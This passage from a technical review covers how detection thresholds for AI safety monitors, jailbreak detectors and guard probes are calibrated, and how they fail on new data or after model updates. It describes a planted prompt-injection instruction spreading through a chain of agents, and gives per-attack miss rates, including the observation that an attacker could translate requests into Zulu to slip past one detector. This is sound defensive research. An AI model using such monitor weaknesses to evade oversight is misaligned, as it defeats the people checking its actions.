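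Siffer and colleagues tried the method on network traffic, with a budget of 1 in 10,000 per 50-millisecond window. It caught 86% of the malicious connections and falsely flagged just under 4% of the harmless ones. Part of the gap between budget and result arises because the budget applied to windows, while they flagged every connection in a suspicious window. Still, an operator who expected users to experience the budgeted rate would have been far off.

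Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, compared target and achieved rates more directly, using an anomaly detector on seven public data sets. These are four of the results for a target of 0.1%:

| Data set | Measurements per example | False-alarm rate achieved | Anomalies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (network connections) | 3 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Mammography | 6 | 0.16% | 20% |
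| Satellite | 36 | 0.38% | 51% |
| Optdigits (handwritten digits) | 64 | 1.21% | 1% |

On the last data set, the false-alarm rate was 12 times the target and the detector did no better than random flagging. Asadi attributes this to the difficulty of modelling data with many measurements. Asadi also set the thresholds on the detector's training examples, which detectors usually score as more normal than new ones, so a separate calibration set would probably have helped. The tests did not include false-alarm targets too low to estimate reliably from the data, where operators would most need the method.

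Siffer and colleagues assume that scores are independent and come from a fixed distribution with a single peak, although a variant of their method allows for gradual drift. Scores from agent monitors often violate these assumptions. A monitor that places nearly all its scores at 0 or 1 has no smooth tail to fit, and extrapolation can't predict how a rare kind of legitimate task will score if it never appears in the calibration set.

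### From single actions to whole sessions

Agents need a very low false-alarm rate per action because false alarms accumulate over a session. At a rate of 0.4%, a session of 250 reviewed safe actions has a 1 − 0.996^250 = 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.02% per action. The conformal rule would then need about 4,900 safe actions and the high-probability rule about 14,600, and the 5% calculation would still assume that false alarms within a session are independent.

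*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) avoids that assumption by calibrating on whole sessions. Its monitor keeps a compact summary of what an agent has done and predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. From this it calculates one score for immediate danger and another that also includes risk building up over the session. It blocks the action if the first score reaches one threshold, and holds it for a cautious response if the second reaches another.

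Lin and colleagues set the holding threshold by taking the highest score from each safe session and applying the conformal rule to those maxima. A session contains at least one false alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold, so a 5% limit on maxima that reach the threshold is also a 5% limit on interrupted sessions. Scores within a session can depend on one another in any way, as long as the sessions are comparable. For this limit, the conformal rule needs 19 safe sessions and the high-probability rule needs 59. At 250 actions each, 59 sessions contain about 14,750 actions, so the operator doesn't save much data but no longer has to assume that actions are independent.

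On held-out sessions from the benchmark used for calibration, DreamGuard intervened in 3.7% of safe sessions and 96.3% of unsafe ones. With the same thresholds, its false-alarm rate on three other benchmarks ranged from 9.8% to 29.4%. The 3.7% is also uncertain, because it seems to come from only 27 safe sessions, one of which was a false alarm. Every false-alarm rate reported for the calibration benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests this sample size. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

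Two details of the design could push false alarms above the stated budget. The blocking threshold has its own budget, so the share of safe sessions interrupted for either reason could be as high as the sum of the two budgets. And when there are too few safe sessions to set a threshold that meets the chosen budget, the formula still sets one, at the highest calibration score. With 50 safe sessions and a 1% budget, the average false-alarm rate would be about 2%.

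The right threshold also depends on session length. If an operator sets a threshold that flags 5% of 50-action sessions and users then run 250-action sessions, it will flag about 23% of them, assuming flags on different actions are independent.

An operator might prefer to combine the evidence from many actions instead of relying on the highest score. The operator can turn each action's score into a p-value, which is the share of calibration scores at least as suspicious, after adding 1 to both the count and the total. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, raises too many false alarms here because every p-value depends on the same calibration set. With a large calibration set and three times as many new actions, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a 20.5% rate. They also show how to adjust the cut-off to correct this.

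### Testing a monitor that reads output as it appears

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested session-level calibration on text. As a language model writes, a second model called a verifier repeatedly scores the output so far. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold using complete safe outputs and either the conformal rule or a high-probability rule, which uses a different statistical bound from Tong and colleagues' rule.

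They compared this with e-valuator, a method that trains a separate model for each step and uses the whole history of scores. The tests covered mathematical solutions by two models, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, and two sets of harmful conversations. Both single-threshold rules kept false alarms within budget, but one version of e-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% on solutions by the weaker model, Mistral-7B.

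*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports approximate detection rates for the conformal version at a 20% false-alarm budget, and how much of its output the model had produced, on average, at the time of a correct alarm.

| Data | Unsafe outputs detected: single threshold | Unsafe outputs detected: e-valuator | Output produced before alarm: single threshold | Output produced before alarm: e-valuator |
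|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm (harmful replies) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (attempts to provoke harmful replies) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The single threshold did about as well as e-valuator on the first three data sets and much worse on the last, though its alarms there came earlier. In the bell-curve model, at a 20% false-alarm rate, detecting 32% of unsafe outputs implies a d′ of about 0.4, while detecting 99.5% implies about 3.4. Both cases used the same threshold rule and budget, so the difference came from the scores. Schirmer and colleagues used a verifier trained specifically for FineHarm, but a general-purpose guard model for the red-teaming conversations.

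They also replaced the maths verifier with the probabilities that Mistral-7B had already assigned to its own words. At a budget of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%.

### Capping misses with a few unsafe examples

An operator can also cap the miss rate by applying the same rules to unsafe examples. Nineteen independent unsafe examples are enough to cap it at 5% on average, and 59 are enough to cap it at 5% with 95% confidence. Schirmer and colleagues did this for mathematical solutions and kept misses within the chosen limits, but tight limits led to many false alarms.

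Tong and colleagues set a threshold with few positive examples. Only 60 of their 6,365 historical observations came before the start of a mass killing by a state, and they reserved half of those for setting the threshold. With the best of three prediction methods, they suggest a 20% limit on missed killings, at 90% confidence, for researchers willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

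The assumption that future data will resemble past data is harder to defend for unsafe actions than for safe ones. Attackers, unlike legitimate users, have a reason to change their behaviour to defeat the monitor, so last year's 59 incidents may not resemble next year's.

### A cap on false alarms does not limit misses

Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the conformal guarantee holds for any score, even random noise. A monitor that assigned scores at random could keep its false-alarm rate at 1%, but it would detect only 1% of unsafe actions.

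When safe and unsafe scores overlap heavily, more safe examples help only slightly. With d′ = 0.5 and the minimum of 299 safe examples, the high-probability rule produces an average false-alarm rate of 0.33%, at which the monitor misses nearly 99% of unsafe actions. A million safe examples would bring the false-alarm rate close to the 1% budget, but the monitor would still miss about 97%. Gao also distinguishes having enough data to certify a threshold from having scores that separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

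Even a few unsafe examples can reveal this failure. If a monitor detects none of 20 representative unsafe actions, the operator can be 95% confident that its detection rate is below 14%. A monitor with d′ = 3 would catch about 15 of them on average at the same 1% budget.

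## What happens when a threshold tuned on one benchmark meets other data?

A threshold usually does worse on new data than on the benchmark used to choose it. This is partly because the threshold fits accidents of the benchmark, such as which safe examples happened to score highest, and partly because the benchmark differs from the work an operator sees. A larger benchmark reduces the effect of accidents but doesn't make the benchmark more like the operator's work.

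### Why tuning on the test data flatters a monitor

Suppose a monitor's scores are pure noise. An evaluator tries every threshold on 50 safe and 50 unsafe actions and keeps the one with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. On those actions, the detection rate will exceed the false-alarm rate by an average of 12 percentage points, purely by chance. The average gap is 17 points with 20 actions of each kind and 4 points with 500.

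Bengio, Mariéthoz and Keller (2005), in *The Expected Performance Curve*, argue that a ROC curve has the same flaw, because each point gives the error rates at a threshold that could be chosen only after seeing the test data. They compare this to reporting a model's error on its own training data, which is misleading unless the data set is huge.

The flaw can reverse a comparison between two systems. Bengio and colleagues plotted the curves of two real speaker-verification models, and one model looked better throughout. When they chose each model's threshold on separate data, the other model made fewer errors on the test. They report several such reversals, in text classification as well as biometrics.

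### Fixing the threshold before the test

Biometrics researchers deal with this by choosing the threshold on a calibration set, which they call a development set, before they count errors on a test set. Since the two error rates will no longer be equal on the test set, they often report the average of the two, called the half total error rate (HTER):

- HTER = (false-alarm rate + miss rate) / 2

*Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* describes a contest in which entrants had to submit a threshold along with their scores. They set the threshold where the two error rates were equal on the development data, and the organizers used it to calculate the HTER.

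A single HTER covers only one way of weighing the two errors. The expected performance curve, which Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004) introduced for biometric verification in an earlier paper also called *The Expected Performance Curve*, covers a range of them. For an agent monitor, the procedure is:

1. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for false alarms, which leaves 1 − w for misses.
2. On the development set, find the threshold that minimizes w × false-alarm rate + (1 − w) × miss rate.
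3. Apply that threshold to the test set and record the HTER.
4. Repeat for other weights and plot the HTER against w.

This invented example uses the bell-curve model. Monitor A has a d′ of 2, but its scores are all one standard deviation higher on the test set than on the development set. Monitor B has a d′ of 1.5, and its scores don't shift. Monitor A has the better ROC curve at every point, and its AUROC is 0.92, against 0.86 for monitor B. The table gives the test-set errors at thresholds chosen on the development set. The last two columns use the weighted error from step 2 instead of the HTER.

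| Weight on false alarms | HTER, A | HTER, B | Weighted error, A | Weighted error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 31% | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 23% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 31% | 21% | 15% |

At equal weights, Monitor A would have had an HTER of 16% if its scores had not shifted. With the shift, it does worse than Monitor B, which has the poorer ROC curve. The usual form of the plot can also mislead. In the bottom row, Monitor A has the lower HTER, but an operator who cares four times as much about false alarms as about misses would be better off with B. Bengio and colleagues allow other measures on the vertical axis, and an operator with definite priorities should plot the weighted error.

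Bengio and colleagues also resample the test examples thousands of times to put confidence intervals around the curve. They concede that the method requires setting aside data for a development set, and suggest cross-validation when examples are scarce. Kinnunen and colleagues mention a later extension of the curve to biometric systems under attack.

Speaker recognition tests measure the cost of a badly placed threshold directly. NIST calls the cost at its preset threshold the actual cost, and the cost at the best threshold for the test data the minimum cost. With both errors costing 1 and a base rate of 1%, NIST's normalized cost comes to:

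- normalized cost = miss rate + 99 × false-alarm rate

At the preset threshold, a monitor with d′ = 3 whose scores are correct likelihood ratios misses 51% of unsafe actions and flags 0.12% of safe ones. Its cost is 0.63, the lowest any threshold can achieve. If every score then rises by one standard deviation, the minimum cost stays at 0.63 because the evaluator can raise the threshold by the same amount. The actual cost rises to 2.25 because the fixed threshold now flags 2.1% of safe actions, which makes the monitor worse than allowing every action, at a cost of 1.

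Some contests don't check whether a threshold works on new data. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker-verification challenge, ranks entries by equal error rate and then by minimum cost. Both measures use a threshold chosen after the test scores are known, so a system whose scores drift badly could still win.

Each data set also has to be large enough. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for speaker recognition, recommends at least 30 errors of each type at the operating point of interest, in both the calibration data and the test data. Getting 30 false alarms takes 600 safe examples at a 5% false-alarm rate and 3,000 at 1%. If the monitor misses 10% of unsafe actions, getting 30 misses takes 300 unsafe examples.

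### From curated prompts to real users

Tuning a threshold on one half of a benchmark and testing it on the other guards against a lucky fit, but both halves still come from the same source. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how thresholds perform when the source changes. Their study covers prompts to chat models, not agent actions, so its error rates do not carry over to agent monitors, but thresholds could easily fail in the same way there.

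The study's detectors are built to detect jailbreaks, prompts worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. Four use the model's internal signals, and a simpler baseline, windowed perplexity, flags improbable strings of text. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote.

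| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK, the detector studied most closely, raised 2.3 to 5.4 times as many false alarms as the budget allowed. On Dolly prompts held back from calibration, its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%, so a test on the same source would not have revealed the problem. On WildChat, another collection of real-user prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget.

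With a calibration set of only 200, chance alone could push the true rate up to about 9%, but most of the results are worse than that. To rule out sample size as the cause, Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got fewer false alarms than with Dolly. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either.

Part of the explanation for MTK and the linear probe is that both rely on the same bank of known harmless and malicious examples. MTK compares each prompt with the bank, and the probe trains on it. Because the harmless examples include Dolly prompts, other Dolly prompts look especially harmless and get low scores, so a threshold tuned on them is too low for prompts from other sources. An agent monitor could fail similarly if its developers calibrated it on the kind of tidy test tasks they had used to build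 it.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real-user prompts, false alarms returned to roughly 5%, but detection fell. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the higher rate had come from a threshold that also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless real-user prompts.

### A good ranking that catches few attacks

The average of 57% conceals big differences between kinds of attack. These are some of MTK's results with the thresholds reset on real-user prompts:

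| Attack | Llama-2 AUROC | Llama-2 detection | Mistral AUROC | Mistral detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template plus an optimized suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (translated requests) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| IJP (jailbreaks found in the wild) | 0.981 | 96.3% | 0.985 | 93.8% |

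Under the bell-curve model, MTK's AUROC of 0.942 means it should catch about 73% of SAA prompts at its measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4%. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 7.6%, MTK caught all the SAA prompts.

A jump like this happens when the attack's scores are bunched together. If every SAA prompt received the same score and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher, the AUROC would be 0.942. The detector would catch no SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate below 5.8% and all of them at a rate slightly above it. The real scores come close to this pattern.

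Among the 500 harmless test prompts, a false-alarm rate of 5.4% is 27 prompts and 7.6% is 38. Flagging 11 more harmless prompts therefore separated catching all of the attacks from catching a ninth of them. A slightly different calibration sample could have moved the threshold that far. The miss was more stable on Llama-3, where only 0.2% of SAA attacks were detected despite an AUROC of 0.918.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which could explain the bunching. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 prompts with different requests and the same kind of suffix. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts with the suffix and 93.5% without it, so the suffix caused most of the misses.

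Results were worse under a stricter limit of 1% false alarms. No internal detector of the four caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average for any model, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

Adding examples of the missed attack to MTK's bank helped in some cases and hurt in others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious examples in the bank with prompts resembling SAA and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other attacks fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

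The choice of examples for the bank also affects published results. MTK's developers released it with a random seed for each model. The seed determines the bank, the sampled test prompts and other random parts of the detector. Out of about 50 seeds, the released one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but an operator who builds a new bank can expect a somewhat lower AUROC.

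The attackers in the study used published jailbreaks and did not adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better. But a missed jailbreak prompt does not always lead to harm. Of 40 replies that an automated grader had labelled harmful, people judged that only 3 gave usable help with something dangerous.

### Recalibrating a monitor in a chain of agents

Xiao tested a threshold in a setting closer to real agent use, where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The monitor was DonkeyRail, the text-similarity classifier that flagged every reply containing a complete requested quotation or template. Xiao measured how often it detected a harmless stand-in for an attack.

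An email agent received a request to acknowledge a meeting, along with some old records. One record contained a planted instruction to add seven to a ticket number, print the result, and pass the instruction on. The agent's reply went to a second agent with a new ticket number, and that agent's reply went to a third. Xiao counted the first reply as harmful only if both later agents did the new sums, which they couldn't do by copying an old answer. Of 72 versions of the instruction, 19 spread this way through agents running the model gpt-6-luna, and none spread through agents running gpt-6.1-sol.

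To measure false alarms, Xiao had each model write 192 legitimate replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. Both sets contained the same four kinds of task, including authorized quotation and template reuse, but used different request wording and record formats. The recalibration rule allowed at most three alerts on the calibration replies, and there were none.

| Threshold | Harmful replies detected (Luna) | Legitimate replies flagged (Luna) | Legitimate replies flagged (Sol) |
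|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
| Recalibrated | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

Recalibrating the threshold removed nearly all of the monitor's ability to detect harmful replies and still did not keep false alarms near zero. At the new threshold, the monitor flagged 5% of Luna's harmful replies and 8% of its legitimate ones. For Sol, a threshold that had raised no alarms in calibration flagged 36% of legitimate replies to the new requests.

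The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template score alike, the sample is closer to 24 independent examples than to 192. With 24 examples, the conformal rule can't support a budget below 4%, and Xiao was aiming for under 2%. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used the same templates for calibration and testing, the recalibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 harmful replies. An evaluator who saw only that version would have concluded that the false-alarm rate was under control. Xiao changed both the templates and the record formats in the main experiment, so its results don't show which change caused the failure.

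No threshold would have let this monitor reliably separate Luna's harmful replies from legitimate ones, because its AUROC on that task was only 0.64, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.998 on its developers' test set, but the labels in that set matched the presence of a fixed role-play phrase, which appeared in none of Luna's replies. Xiao proves that, unless one knows something about how such a stand-in label relates to the behaviour that matters, a perfect AUROC on the label is compatible with any AUROC on the behaviour.

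Xiao also found that the published code estimated the classifier's error rates by interpolating between neighbouring points on the ROC curve, so they did not match the actual rates at the stated threshold. When Xiao applied the thresholds and counted the errors, the figures changed for all 21 published versions of the classifier. One version had a reported false-alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, but the count was 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. This error is easy to avoid by counting the decisions made at the chosen threshold.

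### Which examples to tune on, and what to maximize

An operator who has examples of known attacks might expect that adding them to the tuning data can only help. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this idea on image classifiers, before most work on agent monitors. Their monitors tried to reject images that a classifier had labelled wrongly. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats, such as blurred pictures, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they compared four sets of tuning data:

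- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

Thresholds were best when tuned on ordinary images plus the right threat. If the tuning data already included the eight other threats, adding the right one made no detectable difference, because the others had far more influence on the threshold. Without examples of the right threat, tuning on ordinary images alone worked better than adding the other eight. The mixture of threats spread the scores of both correct and incorrect predictions so widely that the threshold was too high or too low, depending on what Dang and colleagues were maximizing.

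This supports calibrating an agent monitor on the operator's own traffic and adding only the attacks the operator expects, but the evidence is indirect. Dang and colleagues mostly report which method ranked higher across 216 cases, not by how much. Their ordinary images also included some that the classifier got wrong, so they were not tuning on safe examples alone.

They started by maximizing F1, a popular measure that combines precision with the detection rate:

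- F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold with the highest F1 rejected every image in the test. F1 does not count safe cases that a monitor correctly allows, so flagging everything scores well when unsafe cases are common. If half the examples are unsafe, flagging everything has an F1 of 0.667. With d′ = 0.5, the highest F1 any threshold can reach on that set is 0.673. That threshold flags about 86% of safe actions, so an operator who copied it would stop most of an agent's work.

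Dang and colleagues got better results by balancing the number of correct and incorrect predictions, or by maximizing the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of safe cases allowed. The geometric mean is zero when a monitor flags everything. In the model of two equal bell curves, maximizing it gives the equal-error threshold, which still doesn't depend on how harmful each type of error is or on base rates.

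Researchers who study anomaly detection in time series, such as readings from machinery, often make these problems worse by reporting the "best F1", which is the highest F1 that any threshold reaches on the test data. An operator cannot reproduce this score, because finding that threshold requires labels for the anomalies that the detector is supposed to find.

Guard models have a similar problem with default thresholds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on prompts and replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For two of them, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. That is good evidence against trusting 0.5 by default. But Tasawong and colleagues found the peak and measured F1 on the same benchmark, so the advantage of 0.1 may be smaller on other data.

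The best threshold also depends on how the benchmark was built. Two of its three parts contain similar numbers of safe and harmful examples, which favours low thresholds when the aim is a high F1. The benchmark also includes "sensitive" items, which annotators considered neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. Sensitive prompts were counted as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. A company with a different policy on such items could need a different threshold for the same model.

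### How to test whether a threshold transfers

The most direct test is to set the threshold on all the benchmarks but one, apply it unchanged to the one left out, and record the false-alarm and detection rates. Repeating this for every benchmark gives a range of results, and the worst of them is a better guide to an unfamiliar workload than the average. If the developers trained the monitor on the benchmarks, they need to retrain it each time without the one left out.

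Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, test their company's detector of malicious prompts on 16 public benchmarks. The detector scored far below the average on one benchmark built around role-play when they left that benchmark out of training. They also apply a single threshold to all the benchmarks and check how far it is from the best threshold for each.

In Goehausen and Sousa's five rounds of cross-validation, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which they describe as tight clustering. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, so the exact threshold evidently made little difference on these data. This is weak evidence of how much it would matter on new data with more scores in the middle of the range. About 73% of the examples were attacks, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 84%. Goehausen and Sousa admit that some comparisons with competitors overstate their detector's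 performance, because they chose the threshold on the same examples that they scored. They also give conflicting descriptions of how they chose the main threshold, and according to one, they chose it on the examples they scored.

Evaluators should report false alarms separately for each source of safe actions. A false-alarm rate of 1% across 16 equally large sources could mean 1% on each, or 16% on one and 0% on the rest. For an agent, the sources might be different teams, tools or kinds of task. In speaker recognition, NIST similarly calculates an error score for each of eight combinations of conditions, such as whether two recordings are in the same language, then averages the scores so that the most common condition doesn't dominate.

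Data from a new agent can also differ from the data used to tune a threshold. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, left out one coding agent at a time to test a system that predicts task success rather than safety. An evaluator can use such a system to stop a run early once the prediction is confident enough. The reliability of its confidence differed little between most pairs of held-out agents. But it persistently overestimated the chance of success for one agent and the chance of failure for another, by about 14 and 11 percentage points respectively. Cao could not establish the same errors on a second benchmark. If safety monitors behave similarly, the existing threshold could work for most new agents, but an operator would have to check each one to find the exceptions. The operator would also have reason to check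 the threshold after an update to the model behind the monitor.

Detection rates need the same breakdown by type of unsafe action, such as deleting data, making payments or granting access, because an attacker can choose whichever type the monitor misses most. For example, an attacker who knew MTK's results on Llama-2 could translate every request into Zulu.

Such a breakdown is uncertain when the groups are small. One kind of jailbreak in Tehabsim and colleagues' study had only 19 prompts, and MTK caught 14 of them on Llama-2. That is a detection rate of 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 91%. An operator may have to stage test attacks to enlarge such a group, and the resulting detection rate applies only to attacks like the ones the testers thought of.

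## Does a threshold still hold after the model behind the monitor is updated?

A threshold often does not hold after an update, and you won't see the problem in AUROC. An update can raise or lower nearly all of a monitor's scores together, which leaves AUROC unchanged but changes the shares of safe and unsafe actions that the old threshold flags.

Operators can't always choose when the model behind a monitor is updated. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a hosted model that scores text and images for harmful content, warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously, so policies based on its scores may need recalibrating. Scores from a probe that reads an agent's internal activity can also drift when the operator updates the agent, even if the probe itself is unchanged.

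### A shift on the bell curves

In the model of two equal bell curves, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new safe mean, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − Φ(1.83), or 3.4%. If the update raises every score by a full standard deviation, the rate is 9.2%.

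| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, d′ = 3 | Detection rate, d′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 1.0% |
| None | 1% | 75% | 3.4% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 9.2% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 20% |

For each value of d′, AUROC is the same in every row. The downward shifts are harder to notice. Users complain when a monitor blocks too much, but one that has become too permissive raises fewer alerts, which can look like an improvement.

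The same shift in scores raises a low false-alarm rate proportionally more than a high one. A shift of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% false-alarm rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8. Even if the mean stays the same, a 20% increase in the standard deviation of the safe scores raises a 1% rate to 2.6%.

### Tests on released models

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured such shifts on public models. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts. They then replaced the model under the probe with a related public release and applied the old probe and threshold to the same prompts. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two data sets, which gave 18 test cells. They counted a threshold as failing if its false-alarm rate at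 least doubled or fell by at least half.

In the first phase, all seven updates started from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Six moved to the instruction-following version of the same model, and one moved to a newer base model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells.

The second phase had nine updates, nearly all between models that could already follow instructions. Six thresholds held, with false-alarm rates between 0.78 and 1.17 times their old values. Two became too strict and one became too permissive. Over both phases, 7 of the 18 thresholds held. These are some of the results:

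| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
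| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73%, 74% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The first row shows the largest rise in false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is not exactly 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 splits of the data.) AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more. Detection nearly doubled, so an operator who tracked only detection would have seen the update as an improvement. If an agent monitor's false-alarm rate rose as much, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task of ten safe actions would go from 10% to 81%, assuming false alarms are independent.

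In the last row, the probe's detection rate halved even though it could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as before. Under the bell-curve model, the two error rates imply a d′ of about 3.0 before the update and 2.9 after. Detection fell almost entirely because the scores moved down relative to the threshold.

These results don't establish that updates to base models are dangerous and later ones mostly harmless, because the prompt format also differed between the phases. Prompts were plain text in the first phase and mostly in each model's chat format in the second. Shire and Kim therefore don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update, although they cite concurrent work in which updates to already instruction-trained models moved thresholds less. When they read the model's activity at the end of the prompt instead of averaging it over the user's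 message, and reselected the layer to match, three of the nine second-phase results changed category. In those three cases, the update had also changed the prompt's format, for example by adding a default system message.

With a 5% target, 12 of the 18 thresholds held, five became too strict and one became too permissive. This is consistent with the bell-curve arithmetic, in which the same shift has a smaller relative effect when the target is looser.

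Many of the extra false alarms can come from legitimate requests that sound suspicious. Shire and Kim also scored 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. A probe at one of Mistral's middle layers flagged 5% of them before the base-to-instruct update and 48% after it.

After the base Mistral model was fine-tuned for 25 steps on a general set of instructions, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on examples meant to make the model safer, it was 21 times its target. More training didn't make the problem worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, but an operator shouldn't assume that the monitor's threshold will still keep false alarms at the target rate after a safety update.

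All these tests used prompts, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. They show that a threshold can fail this way, but not how often an agent monitor's threshold will.

### When the ranking changes as well

Some updates damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, update, topic and probe. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 2% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

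Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria for an outdated probe to their 18 cells. None of the cells met the criteria, although 11 of the thresholds had failed. The two studies used different models, data and training, and Shire and Kim can't explain why their fine-tuning hurt AUROC less than Duan's did. Whatever the reason, an operator has to check both the ranking and the threshold.

The old threshold may still be wrong after the monitor's ranking is repaired. Duan fitted a map from the updated model's internal activity back to the old model's, which repaired all 111 outdated probes in a targeted test. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method without changing the threshold, the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 of 27 with the other.

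### Estimating the change from the mean and spread

Shire and Kim found that two numbers explain most of the change in false alarms: the mean and the standard deviation of the safe scores. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for their values before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for their values after it. The model moves each old score x to:

- new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The predictive model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. Before seeing any second-phase scores, Shire and Kim predicted that the resulting rates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.5 in at least 80% of 63 cases, which covered several layers of each model. They were accurate in 90%. Many of the actual rates had barely changed, which made them easy to predict. Among the 22 that had changed substantially, the predictive model was accurate in 17, while a version that used only the change in the mean was accurate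 in 9.

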